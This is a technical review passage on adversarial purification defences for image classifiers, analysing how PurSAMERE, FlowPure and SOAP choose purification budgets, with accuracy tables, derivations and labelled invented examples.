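*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) purifies sound recordings before a detector decides whether the speech is real. It selects the noise level on a separate development set, from 15 levels between 20 and 300 steps. This keeps the test recordings out of the choice, but the search is repeated for every combination of detector and attack, so a defender would need to know the attack in advance to use the same procedure.

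| Method | Labelled data behind the choice | Attack assumed or simulated | Relation to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Clean images | A maximum size | On CIFAR-10, the budget equals the largest attack tested |
| Nie and colleagues | No separate set described | AutoAttack and a spatial distortion | Same attacks |
| Lee and Kim | No separate set described | PGD+EOT | Same attack |
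| *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* | Development set | Each attack in turn | Same attacks, other recordings |
| Hoang and colleagues | No separate set described | A maximum size in ℓ2 | Results reported for three budgets |

Simulating too weak an attack can be worse than simulating none. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that can pull its output back towards the received image during denoising, which has much the same effect as a smaller budget. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without this pull and with two versions of it, one measuring closeness by squared error and the other by structural similarity.

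| Pull towards the received image | Clean | BPDA | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions perform about the same under BPDA, so a defender who validated with clean images and BPDA would choose the structural similarity version for its clean accuracy. But that version is by far the worst under PGD+EOT with gradients computed through the purifier. The pull preserves the attack along with the image, and BPDA's approximate gradient is too crude to exploit this.

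### PurSAMERE and the choice of radius

PurSAMERE, the purifier of Hoang and colleagues, has an explicit budget, and they report its results at three settings. It searches near the received image for a point that a denoising network can reconstruct well. To score an image x, it adds random noise of standard deviation σ, removes the noise with the network and measures how far the result lies from x:

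R(x) = average of ‖x − denoised(x + σ · noise)‖² / σ²

For small σ, this error is approximately

R(x) ≈ n + σ² · ‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² · tr(∇s(x))

where n is the number of colour values and s is the gradient of the log-density, which points towards more typical images. The first term is the same for every image. The second is smallest where the log-density is level, which can be at a peak, a valley or a saddle point. The third term, the sum of the log-density's curvatures, is lowest where the log-density curves downwards, so it favours peaks. A low error therefore suggests that x lies near a peak of the data distribution, where Hoang and colleagues expect classifiers to be more reliable.

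The network is imperfect, so R also has narrow dips that correspond to no real peak. To avoid them, the purifier minimises the worst error in a small neighbourhood:

minimise  max R(x + e) over ‖e‖ ≤ 1.5  subject to  ‖x − x_adv‖ ≤ ε_pfy

with all lengths in ℓ2. It starts at the received image and takes one step at each of 232 noise levels, from σ = 50 down to σ = 0.01. Each step first moves a distance of 1.5 in the direction that raises R, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the image. If the result lies outside the permitted radius, the purifier moves it back to the boundary. The noise samples are fixed in advance, so the same input always produces the same output.

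Hoang and colleagues set the radius to 2, 2.5 and 3, which they describe as two to three times the attack budget in ℓ2. The attacks in the table, however, are bounded by 8/255 in ℓ∞. The gray-box attack is PGD and the adaptive attack uses BPDA, both with 20 steps.

| Radius | Clean | Gray-box | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

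Validation would select radius 2 against the gray-box attack and radius 3 against the adaptive attack. These are the smallest and largest radii tested, so the best radius may be below 2 for the first attack and above 3 for the second. The rule from *PixelDefend* does not determine which radius to choose, since all three overestimate the attack. A defender who counts 90 per cent clean accuracy as high would choose radius 2, and one who accepts 85 per cent could choose radius 3.

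Gray-box accuracy falls as the radius grows, but the gap between clean and gray-box accuracy shrinks from 3.3 points at radius 2 to 1.5 at radius 3. This is a sign of under-cleaning at radius 2. The larger radius removes more of the attack, but the accuracy lost to over-cleaning exceeds the gain.

Radius 2 is too small against the adaptive attack, even though it exceeds 1.74, the greatest ℓ2 length of an 8/255 attack. A plausible explanation, which Hoang and colleagues did not test, is that the purifier searches for a peak, and the clean image may not be one. If the nearest suitable peak is a distance D from the clean image, an attack can place the received image up to D + 1.74 from that peak. The purifier is then certain to have the peak within reach only if D is at most the radius minus 1.74, which is 0.26 at radius 2 and 1.26 at radius 3. The radius may therefore have to cover the distance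 to the peak as well as the attack.

Part of the gain may also come from the classifier, whose training data included images purified at radius 3. Training a separate classifier for each radius would have made the comparison fairer.

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, provide a comparison without this complication. They use one standard classifier throughout, and their purifier adds Gaussian noise to the input and removes it with a trained network. The adaptive attack is DiffHammer, which uses gradients through the purifier and concentrates on weaknesses that many of its random runs have in common. On CIFAR-10:

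| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean | Gray-box PGD | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.40% | 88.42% | 17.88% |
| 0.15 | 91.59% | 88.22% | 36.39% |
| 0.2 | 89.22% | 85.99% | 42.27% |
| 0.25 | 86.60% | 83.19% | 43.29% |
| 0.3 | 83.80% | 79.86% | 42.49% |

The pattern is the same. The least noise works best against the gray-box attack, and 0.25 works best against DiffHammer, although the results from 0.2 upwards are too close to tell apart. So the pattern does not depend on training the classifier on purified images.

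PurSAMERE's adaptive figures may still be too high, because they were measured using BPDA's approximate gradient. For three diffusion-type purifiers, Lee and Kim found that attacks with better gradients lowered robust accuracy by 33 to 52 points compared with BPDA. Hoang and colleagues ran a longer attack of 200 steps on 1,000 images, and accuracy at radius 3 was 67.9 per cent. But that attack used the same approximate gradient, so it gives little evidence of what a better gradient would do.

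### The share of inputs under attack

Clean and robust accuracy pull in opposite directions, so the best radius depends on how many inputs attackers have altered. If that share is p, then overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy

With the clean and adaptive figures for PurSAMERE, this gives 91.18 − 43.01p for radius 2, 88.45 − 25.10p for radius 2.5 and 85.68 − 16.60p for radius 3. Moving from radius 2 to 2.5 loses 2.73 points on clean images and gains 15.18 on attacked ones. The loss and gain balance when p = 2.73 / (2.73 + 15.18), or about 15 per cent. Moving from 2.5 to 3 loses 2.77 points and gains 5.73, which balance at about 33 per cent. Radius 2 is best when p is below 15 per cent, radius 2.5 when it is between 15 and 33 per cent, and radius 3 when it is higher.

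| Share attacked | Radius 2 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.0% | 87.2% | 84.9% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.9% | 77.4% |

These thresholds assume that every attacker knows the purifier. If none did, radius 2 would be the best of the three at any share, because it has the highest gray-box and clean accuracy. If half did, the thresholds would rise to about 28 and 64 per cent.

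The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. If a mistake on an attacked image counts ten times as much as one on an ordinary image, the original thresholds fall to about 2 and 5 per cent. A defender of a payment system may therefore want the largest radius even if attacks are rare.

The effect of a larger budget also depends on the task. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on eyeglasses and smile classifiers for the same face dataset, using BPDA+EOT at 16/255. Raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 0.10 points for eyeglasses and 2.16 for smiles. Robust accuracy rose by 1.16 points for eyeglasses, which is within the margin of error, and by 3.39 for smiles. From these figures, the higher setting gives better overall accuracy when more than about 8 per cent of inputs are attacked for eyeglasses, and about 39 per cent for smiles. The extra noise may reduce clean accuracy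 more for smiles because a smile can depend on small details around the mouth, while glasses are large and distinct.

Researchers who combine clean and robust accuracy in one validation score implicitly assume a value for p. The study of audio deepfakes weights the two equally, roughly as a defender would if they expected half of all inputs to be attacks. The share is probably far lower in most ordinary uses.

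The defender does not know p, the share of inputs that are attacks, and an adversary can change it. Suppose a defender uses radius 2 because only 5 per cent of inputs are attacks. An adaptive attacker then succeeds about half the time and has an incentive to send more. If attacks reach 50 per cent of inputs, overall accuracy is nearly 8 points lower than it would be with radius 3.

Without an estimate of p, a defender can compare the most that each radius could lose relative to the best of the three. Radius 2 loses up to 20.9 points and radius 2.5 up to 5.7, both when every input is an attack. Radius 3 loses up to 5.5 points, when no input is an attack. A cautious defender would therefore rule out radius 2, but the other two are nearly tied. This method guards against the worst case even if it is unlikely, so it loses several points of clean accuracy if attacks are rare.

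### What knowledge of the attack is worth

The purifiers described so far use an assumed attack only to set the budget. Collaert and colleagues also trained purifiers directly on attacked images, which lets them compare a defender who knows the attack with one who does not.

In training, the method attacks a clean image, picks a random point on the straight line between the attacked and clean versions, and teaches a network to predict the direction and distance from the attacked version to the clean one. At test time, the purifier starts at the received image and follows the network's predictions in ten small steps. It has no ε_pfy and adds no noise. The attack sizes used in training determine how far the network learns to move an image.

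For PGD, these sizes ranged from zero to 0.05, or about 13/255, so the largest were about 1.6 times the 8/255 used in the test. Collaert and colleagues included very small attacks so that the network would learn to leave nearly clean images almost unchanged. They trained a second purifier on Carlini-Wagner attacks. The table compares both purifiers with the one trained on Gaussian noise, at a noise level of 0.15, on CIFAR-10.

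| Purifier trained on | Clean | Gray-box PGD | Gray-box Carlini-Wagner | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.00% | 92.23% | 91.45% | 1.17% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.96% | 87.33% | 94.36% | 1.11% |
| Gaussian noise | 91.59% | 88.22% | 89.51% | 36.39% |

When the test attack matches those used in training, knowing the attack raises robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points and clean accuracy by more than 4 points. Clean accuracy slightly exceeds the 95.81 per cent that the classifier reaches without a purifier, so over-cleaning has practically disappeared. For PGD the match is very close, because the test attack used the same number of steps and step size as the training attacks.

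The advantage is larger if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. The Gaussian purifier's output varies randomly, and when Collaert and colleagues submitted each PGD image ten times, only 70.75 per cent of the images received the right label every time. The purifier trained on PGD always returns the same output for the same image, so its accuracy stays at 92.23 per cent.

If the defender expects the wrong attack, the result depends on which attack they expected. Training on PGD still beats Gaussian noise against Carlini-Wagner, but training on Carlini-Wagner does slightly worse than Gaussian noise against PGD. Collaert and colleagues suggest that PGD's changes are larger and more spread out, so the network learns a more general correction from them.

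The mismatch is far more serious on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Under PGD, the purifier trained on Carlini-Wagner reaches 28.67 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.58 per cent for the Gaussian purifier. Even the purifier trained on PGD reaches only 52.90 per cent, so knowing the attack does not always help. However, the PGD-trained purifier keeps clean accuracy at 80.75 per cent, while the Gaussian purifier lowers it to 68.13 per cent.

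Training on the ordinary attack does not help against DiffHammer, which reduces both attack-trained purifiers to about 1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Collaert and colleagues argue that attackers who don't know about the purifier are the more realistic threat, which would clearly favour the attack-trained purifiers. If all attackers use DiffHammer, the purifier trained on PGD has higher overall accuracy than the Gaussian purifier when less than about 11 per cent of inputs are attacked, and lower accuracy above that share.

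## Choosing the budget for each input from a loss that needs no label

A fixed budget allows as much change to an unattacked image as to a heavily attacked one. Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification (SOAP), the method of Shi and colleagues, purifies each image at several budgets and uses the auxiliary loss to choose among them. This choice requires neither a label nor an assumed attack size.

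### How SOAP works

SOAP requires a network trained on two tasks at once. An encoder f turns the image into a list of numbers called its representation. From these numbers, a classifier g predicts the label and an auxiliary head h performs a self-supervised task, meaning one whose correct answer comes from the image itself. Training adjusts all three parts to

minimise L_cls(g(f(x)), y) + α · L_aux(x)

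where α sets the weight of the auxiliary task. It is 100 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.5 or 1 for CIFAR-10, depending on the task. Because g and h share the encoder, the auxiliary loss can respond to an attack aimed at g.

*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) avoids joint training by training only a small auxiliary network on features from the next-to-last layer of a finished classifier. Its purifier otherwise resembles SOAP, but uses one fixed budget, twice the attack budget.

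At test time SOAP keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. For a received image x_in and a single budget ε_pfy, it starts with a change δ of zero and repeats these steps:

1. Compute L_aux(x_in + δ) and its gradient with respect to every colour value.
2. Replace δ with δ − γ · sign(gradient), where γ is the step length.
3. Cut every entry of δ back to the range from −ε_pfy to ε_pfy.
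4. Cut the colour values of x_in + δ back to the range from 0 to 1.

The minus sign makes the loss fall. One equation in the paper has a plus sign instead, which is evidently a misprint because the paper's algorithm subtracts.

SOAP takes five steps of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, so no colour value can move by more than 20/255, however large the budget. On MNIST, it takes five steps of 0.1 and is tested against PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3. Shi and colleagues found that a few large steps work better than many small ones, which can leave the search stuck in a local minimum close to the attacked image. Large steps are less precise, so SOAP also adds random noise to the training images to help the classifier tolerate the remaining errors.

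SOAP runs this procedure on an image for every budget on a list and records the final losses. It then chooses ε_min-aux, Shi and colleagues' name for the smallest budget that minimises the loss, and classifies the image purified at that budget.

### Three auxiliary losses

The auxiliary task must be one that attacks disrupt, with a loss that depends on every pixel and takes little compute. Shi and colleagues use three tasks, each on the kind of image it suits.

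The first is reconstruction, in which h is a decoder that rebuilds the image from its representation:

L_aux = ‖x − h(f(x + η))‖²

Here η is random noise, which SOAP adds in training but not at test time. SOAP uses only the reconstruction loss to decide how to change the input, and never passes the rebuilt image to the classifier. Shi and colleagues use this task on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to rebuild.

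For CIFAR-10 they use rotation prediction, with four copies of the image turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees:

L_aux = −Σ log p_ω(x_ω), summed over the four angles ω

where x_ω is the copy turned by ω and p_ω is the probability that the network gives to the correct angle. The task makes little sense for digits, since 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9.

The other CIFAR-10 task is agreement between two altered copies, a₁(x) and a₂(x), of the same image:

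L_aux = ‖g(f(a₁(x))) − g(f(a₂(x)))‖²

The classifier g also serves as the auxiliary head, and the loss compares its raw class scores. At test time, a₁ leaves the image unchanged so that the loss uses every pixel, and a₂ always flips and crops it. Croce and colleagues write this loss without the square. Squaring changes the length of the gradient but not its sign, so the purifier takes the same steps either way.

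A low auxiliary loss does not guarantee the right class. The agreement loss, for example, is zero whenever the network gives both copies of an image the same scores, even if it classifies a dog as a truck.

Shi and colleagues found that rotation prediction worked well in training but tended to underestimate the budget at test time. They therefore kept the cross-entropy loss above for training, but during purification they used the mean squared error between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the true angle and 0 for the others. They report that this makes the task harder and improves robust accuracy.

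The underestimate probably arose because recognising how a photograph is rotated is easier than telling a cat from a dog. A small change to the input may be enough for the network to recognise all four angles, and the loss can then fall little further even if the attack still affects the predicted class.

It is less obvious why squared error should be harder. One possible reason is that copies whose angle the network gets badly wrong influence the purifier less under squared error than under cross-entropy. If the correct angle has a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6 and still rises steeply as the probability falls. The sum of squared errors for one copy never exceeds 2 and is nearly flat at that point, so the purifier may need a larger change to correct the worst copies. But squared error is also flatter when the prediction is nearly right, which could make the loss level off even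 earlier. The evidence for the replacement is that it worked better in practice.

### The elbow argument

As the purification budget grows from zero, the auxiliary loss typically falls steeply and then flattens. The elbow is the budget at which it roughly stops falling. To read the elbow as an estimate of the attack size, a defender has to accept three premises:

- An attack raises the auxiliary loss.
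- As the budget grows, the loss keeps falling until the purifier has undone the attack.
- After that, the loss levels off.

There is good evidence that attacks usually raise the loss. Shi and colleagues found a higher average loss on attacked images than on clean ones. Mao and colleagues found the same with a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of one image have similar features and copies of different images do not. The attacks targeted only the classifier and raised this loss as a side effect.

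Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, support the premise with a theorem about masked autoencoders, networks that reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. To do so, the network gives each visible patch a weight, called attention. The theorem has the form

L_attacked ≥ ½ · L_clean + ½ · (K · A − c)

where the two losses are averages over a set of images, A is the average squared change in the attention weights, and K and c are constants. The bound guarantees an increase only if K · A − c is larger than L_clean. An attack that fools the classifier while hardly changing the attention could therefore leave the reconstruction loss where it was.

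The claim that the loss keeps falling until the attack is gone is weaker. Once the budget is large enough to reach the clean image, the lowest attainable loss is no higher than the clean image's loss, but the search may find another image with an equally low loss at a much smaller budget.

Mao and colleagues compared the classifier's features for clean, attacked and repaired images. When a repair restored the correct class, it brought the features on average only about 10 per cent closer to those of the clean image. The loss can therefore be low and the label correct while much of the attack's effect on the features remains, so an elbow in the loss may lie well below the attack size.

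Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* that purification with an auxiliary loss alone often corrects too little. They add a second signal that needs no label, the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is low when the classifier is confident. Their purifier first makes the prediction less certain and then more certain, while lowering the auxiliary loss and staying within ε_pfy.

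They also found that stronger attacks tend to produce lower entropy, and they use this to adjust how strongly entropy influences the purifier. But entropy alone would be a poor basis for the budget, because easy clean images also produce low entropy. A defender who gave every low-entropy image a large budget would purify many clean images unnecessarily.

The loss can also keep falling after the attack is gone, because the purifier can produce an image that suits the auxiliary task better than the original photograph did. Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022), in *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, describe this as over-fitting the image to one task and use several tasks at once to avoid it. They report better clean and robust accuracy than with a single task. A change that lowers several losses is less likely to result from a peculiarity of one of them, though it could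 still alter the class.

### From an average curve to a single image

The main evidence for the elbow comes from plots of average auxiliary loss against purification budget for images under PGD attack. The purifier lowers the loss to about the level of clean images, and Shi and colleagues observe that the elbow slightly overestimates ε_adv in every case.

They regard the overestimate as helpful because a slightly larger budget improved accuracy. They attribute this to the network having learned to cope with noise. On CIFAR-10, the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25/255, which is more than the purifier can change any colour value. However, the training noise is random, while the purifier's change follows the network's own gradient, so a network that tolerates the noise may not tolerate the purifier's change.

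The plots also don't show whether the elbow measures the largest change the attacker was allowed or the change it actually made, because PGD tends to use its full allowance and the two are nearly the same. If the elbow measures anything about the attack, it should be the actual change, since unused allowance does not affect the image. The experiments also use only one PGD budget for each dataset, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A stronger test would vary the attack size and check that the elbow moves with it.

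Individual images can have elbows in different places even if the average elbow is accurate. Suppose the loss levels off at 4/255 for half the images and at 12/255 for the other half. The average loss falls quickly up to 4/255, more slowly up to 12/255, and then stays flat. Against an attack of 8/255, an elbow at 12/255 would look like a modest overestimate, but a rule applied to each image would give half of them a budget of 4/255, which is too small to undo the attack.

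If no individual curve ever rises, the average can be flat only where every individual curve is flat. The average therefore stops falling only once every curve has levelled off, and many may have done so earlier. This alone could make the average curve's elbow overestimate the typical image's elbow. The average plot is a reason to try the rule on individual images, but only a comparison with the best budget for each image can show how well it works there.

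### Why the lowest loss can never rise with the budget

With an exact search, no individual curve can rise. Let B(ε) be the set of valid images within a distance ε of the received image, and let M(ε) be the lowest auxiliary loss in that set. Take two budgets with ε₁ ≤ ε₂. Any image within ε₁ of the received image is also within ε₂ of it, so the smaller ball lies inside the larger one:

B(ε₁) ⊆ B(ε₂)

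Let x₁ be an image in B(ε₁) that reaches the lowest loss there. Since x₁ also belongs to B(ε₂), the lowest loss in the larger ball cannot be higher than the loss of x₁:

M(ε₂) ≤ L_aux(x₁) = M(ε₁)

So a larger budget never raises the minimum loss. The proof works for any norm and any auxiliary loss that has a minimum in each ball, even if the loss is unrelated to the correct class.

The auxiliary loss therefore cannot be used to detect over-cleaning. Even if a budget of 16/255 lets the purifier erase the features that identify a dog, the minimum loss at 16/255 is no higher than at 8/255. The largest budget on the list always has the lowest loss, so a smaller one can be chosen only when the two tie and the tie-breaking rule favors it.

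The results of Hoang and colleagues illustrate this problem for another loss, reconstruction error. Increasing their search radius from 2 to 3 could not raise the minimum error, but both clean and gray-box accuracy fell. A defender who chose the radius with the lowest attainable error would have chosen 3, unless the two were tied.

The proof also implies that if the search were exact and every budget were on the list, the smallest budget that minimises SOAP's loss would equal the distance from the received image to the nearest image with the lowest loss within reach. This distance is the size of the attack if that nearest image is the clean original, but otherwise the two can differ considerably.

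Let c be the distance from the clean image to the nearest lowest-loss image, and let d be the size of the attack. If the same lowest-loss images are within reach before and after the attack, the chosen budget is at least c − d, or zero if c − d is negative, and at most c + d. For example, if c = 6/255 and d = 8/255, the budget can be anywhere from 0 to 14/255. An attack can reduce the chosen budget if it happens to move the image towards one with a low auxiliary loss.

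### When the recorded loss does rise

SOAP's five signed steps do not find the exact minimum, so the losses it records can rise with the budget. For example, suppose a single colour value starts at 109 and the loss is its distance from 100. With a step length of 4 and a budget of 8, the value moves to 105 and then to 101, the lowest value the budget allows, for a final loss of 1. With a budget of 16, the value moves to 105, 101, 97, back to 101 and finally to 97, for a final loss of 3.

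The recorded loss has tripled, although the lowest attainable loss has fallen from 1 to 0. It rose because the step was too long and the search overshot, not because class information was removed. A defender who saw such a curve might mistake the rise for a sign of over-cleaning.

The purifier could prevent these rises by keeping the best image it has found at any smaller budget. The choice of budget would then depend on how the rule treats ties and near-ties, as in the exact case.

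### A worked example

The curve in this table is invented.

| Budget (in 1/255) | Auxiliary loss | Fall per 1/255 since the previous budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | – |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.175 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0 |

The lowest loss is 0.88, at budgets of 12 and 16. SOAP's strict rule picks the smaller of the two, 12. A rule with a tolerance of 0.05 picks 8, the smallest budget with a loss of at most 0.93. The losses at 8 and 12 differ by 0.02, about half a per cent of the total fall in loss, but a budget of 12 is 50 per cent larger than a budget of 8.

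A third rule might choose the sharpest bend, which is at 4, where the fall in loss per unit of budget drops from 0.75 to 0.175. All three answers are defensible readings of "elbow". Shi and colleagues describe the elbow as the point where the loss *approximately* stops decreasing, which fits the rule with a tolerance, but for individual images they select the smallest budget that minimises the loss.

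The strict rule is also sensitive to rounding. If the last two losses were 0.8804 and 0.8801, the rule would pick 16 instead of 12. Exact ties should be rare, since a computer stores the loss to many more digits. On CIFAR-10, ties are certain only among budgets of 20/255 or more, where the limit no longer restricts the purifier's five steps, so every budget gives the same image.

The curve doesn't determine which budget is right. If the attack changed the image by 8/255, purification with a budget of 8 can reach the clean image, and a budget of 12 allows unnecessary change. If the attack was 12/255, a budget of 8 leaves at least 4/255 of it in the most heavily altered pixels. The spacing of the candidate budgets matters too, because a curve that levels off at 5 or 6 would also give a budget of 8.

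### Why clean images can receive a positive budget

Ideally, the rule would choose a budget of zero for an unattacked image. It does so only if no purified version on the list has a lower auxiliary loss than the original. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, but it does not ensure that each photograph has a lower loss than all similar images. On a new clean image, the gradient with respect to the colour values is almost never zero, so some small change will lower the loss. With an exact search, the rule, applied strictly, would then choose a positive budget.

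Suppose a clean image has losses of 0.95, 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.88 at the budgets in the table. These numbers are also invented. The strict rule gives a budget of 8, although purification lowers the loss by only 0.07. A tolerance of 0.05 reduces the budget to 2, and a tolerance of 0.10 reduces it to zero. The attacked image in the table still receives a budget of 8 at the larger tolerance.

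A tolerance could therefore spare many clean images from purification. A defender could set it without labels or a simulated attack, by measuring how much purification usually lowers the loss on clean images. But an attack that raises the loss by less than the tolerance would go untreated. The tolerance also has to be an absolute amount. If it were 5 per cent of the total fall in loss, it would shrink along with the fall, and the rule would pick a budget of 8 for both the clean and the attacked image.

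SOAP's step length can make an unnecessary budget more harmful. At budgets of 12/255 or more, a colour value that takes all five steps cannot return to where it started, because it moves an odd number of equal steps and the limit takes effect too late to change this. Except for values close to black or full brightness, almost every colour value ends at least 4/255 from the original, even if it did not need to change.

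In practice, the search alters clean images too. On one CIFAR-10 network trained with the agreement task, it lowered clean accuracy from 86.36 to 84.07 per cent. Mao and colleagues also found that increasing their purifier's budget often lowered clean accuracy further.

### What the search costs

Each purification step sends the image forward through the network to compute the loss and then back again to compute the gradient. According to Croce and colleagues, SOAP tries 11 budgets, with five steps for each and two copies of the image at every step when it uses the agreement loss. This comes to

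11 × 5 × 2 = 110 forward and backward passes

plus one more forward pass to classify the result. Rotation prediction needs four copies, so the same search would take 220 forward and backward passes.

Croce and colleagues measured the total time at 518 times that of ordinary classification, so a system that normally handles 1,000 images a second would handle about two. The extra computation at test time is not negligible for a service that receives thousands of photographs, though Shi and colleagues' earlier description of it as "practically negligible per sample" may be true for someone who classifies only one.

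Most of the computation comes from trying so many budgets. If the time is roughly proportional to the number of passes, purification at one fixed budget would take about 47 times as long as ordinary classification. The 11 searches are independent, so a defender with enough hardware could run them in parallel to shorten the wait, though without reducing the total computation.

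## How close the chosen budget comes to the best one

SOAP's search over 11 budgets is worth the computation only if the auxiliary loss selects good ones. To test this, Shi and colleagues compare the chosen budget with an oracle budget. They find the oracle budget by purifying each test image at every candidate budget and using its true label to pick one at which the classifier is correct, if there is one. The results below are from 2021 and from attacks that did not take the purifier into account. Stronger tests later measured SOAP's robust accuracy at a few per cent.

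Oracle accuracy is the share of images that at least one candidate budget gets right. Shi and colleagues correctly use it as an upper bound on SOAP's accuracy, because no rule that chooses among the same purified images can do better. They also call it an upper bound of purification, which is too broad because a different auxiliary loss would produce different purified images and so a different bound.

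The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, the smaller of the two networks tested on that dataset. The PGD attack size is 8/255.

| Auxiliary loss | Images | No purification | Budget chosen by the loss | Oracle budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Clean | 86.36% | 84.07% | 94.06% |
| Agreement | PGD | 0.15% | 51.42% | 62.29% |
| Rotation | Clean | 73.64% | 71.97% | 87.57% |
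| Rotation | PGD | 0.47% | 38.53% | 39.40% |

### Errors of budget and errors of direction

When SOAP mislabels an image that another candidate budget would have classified correctly, the error comes from the choice of budget. If no candidate budget gives the right label, the cause is usually that the auxiliary loss moved the image in a direction that missed the right class at every distance tried.

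*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes two kinds of failure when a language model attempts a problem several times. Either every attempt is wrong, or at least one is right but the selector doesn't choose it. On a set of programming tasks, one model solved 67.0 per cent with a single attempt. At least one of eight attempts was right on 79.0 per cent of the tasks, and the selector chose a right one on 76.4 per cent. The selector therefore gained 9.4 of the 12 percentage points that a perfect selector would have gained, or 78 per cent.

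The same calculation for SOAP under PGD gives 83 per cent with the agreement loss and 98 per cent with the rotation loss. Using the rotation loss to choose the budget therefore works almost perfectly, but robust accuracy is much lower than with the agreement loss. Sorting 100 attacked images by outcome shows why accuracy is lower.

| Outcome under PGD | Agreement | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the chosen budget | 51.4 | 38.5 |
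| Right only at another candidate budget | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong at every candidate budget | 37.7 | 60.6 |

With the rotation loss, even a perfect choice of budget would rescue fewer than one attacked image in a hundred, because the weakness is in the direction in which purification changes the image.

The network mislabelled some of the 60.6 images even before the attack, since it gets 26.4 per cent of clean images wrong without purification. But for at least 34 images in every 100, the network's label was correct before the attack and no candidate budget restored it. For the agreement loss, the number is at least 24. SOAP's long steps may have caused some of these failures.

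The rotation loss shows the same pattern under PGD in the other experiments. The oracle adds 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 with the larger Wide-ResNet-28, and 0.3 and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 with the two networks. With the agreement loss, the oracle adds 4 to 11 points.

The results differ under other attacks. For ResNet-18 with the rotation loss, oracle accuracy is 79.80 per cent under Carlini-Wagner and 84.34 per cent under DeepFool, but the chosen budgets reach only about 68 per cent under both. These attacks seldom push an image far past the point where its label changes, so a short move in roughly the right direction is often enough to correct it. The direction matters more under PGD. One cannot tell from the accuracies whether the budgets chosen under Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool were too large or too small.

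### The cost on clean images

The natural comparison for a clean image is a budget of zero. Relative to that, the chosen budget lowers ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 2.3 points with the agreement loss and 1.7 points with the rotation loss. The shortfall looks much larger against the oracle, at 10.0 and 15.6 points respectively.

The chosen budget reduces clean accuracy most on CIFAR-100 with Wide-ResNet-28 and the agreement loss. Clean accuracy is 74.04 per cent without purification, 61.01 per cent at the chosen budget and 82.74 per cent with the oracle. The rule therefore loses 13 points by altering images that needed no change, but it raises accuracy under PGD from 0.49 to 37.53 per cent. At these accuracies, purification improves overall accuracy only if attackers have altered more than about 26 per cent of the inputs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same loss, the threshold is about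 4 per cent.

Purification can also raise clean accuracy. With Wide-ResNet-28 and the rotation loss, clean accuracy rises from 88.68 to 90.94 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by half a percentage point on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-18 and the same loss, it falls on both datasets. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Even the improved figure of 90.94 per cent is below the 95.13 per cent that Wide-ResNet-28 reaches with ordinary training and no defence. SOAP's training lowers clean accuracy somewhat before any purification. On CIFAR-10, this drop is largest for ResNet-18 with the rotation loss, where training lowers accuracy by 16.9 points and purification by only another 1.7.

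### Why the oracle sets the bar too high

With the agreement loss, ResNet-18 has an oracle accuracy of 94.06 per cent on clean images, compared with 90.54 per cent for an undefended ResNet-18 with ordinary training. These images contain no attack, so the oracle must be correcting ordinary mistakes. Without purification, SOAP's network mislabels 13.64 per cent of clean images, and some candidate budget gives the right label for more than half of these.

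Some of these corrections may be genuine, since a rule that didn't use the labels also corrected more mistakes than it caused in the Wide-ResNet-28 example. Many others are probably luck. If an image lies close to the border between two classes, a small change can move it to either side, and the oracle succeeds if even one change moves it to the correct side.

An invented example shows how much this can inflate the bound. Suppose that 80 of 100 clean images get the right label at every budget. The other 20 are borderline, and each purification gives each of them the right label with probability one half, whatever the budget. Any single budget then yields 90 correct labels on average. The oracle's average rises with the number of independent tries it has.

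| Independent tries | Single budget | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | 90% | 98.75% |
| 11 | 90% | 99.99% |

No budget is better than any other here, so a selection rule can gain nothing by choosing among them. The oracle's accuracy still makes it look as if a better rule could gain up to ten points. SOAP's 11 purified images are not independent, because neighbouring budgets produce similar results, but even two independent tries are enough to produce a gap of five points.

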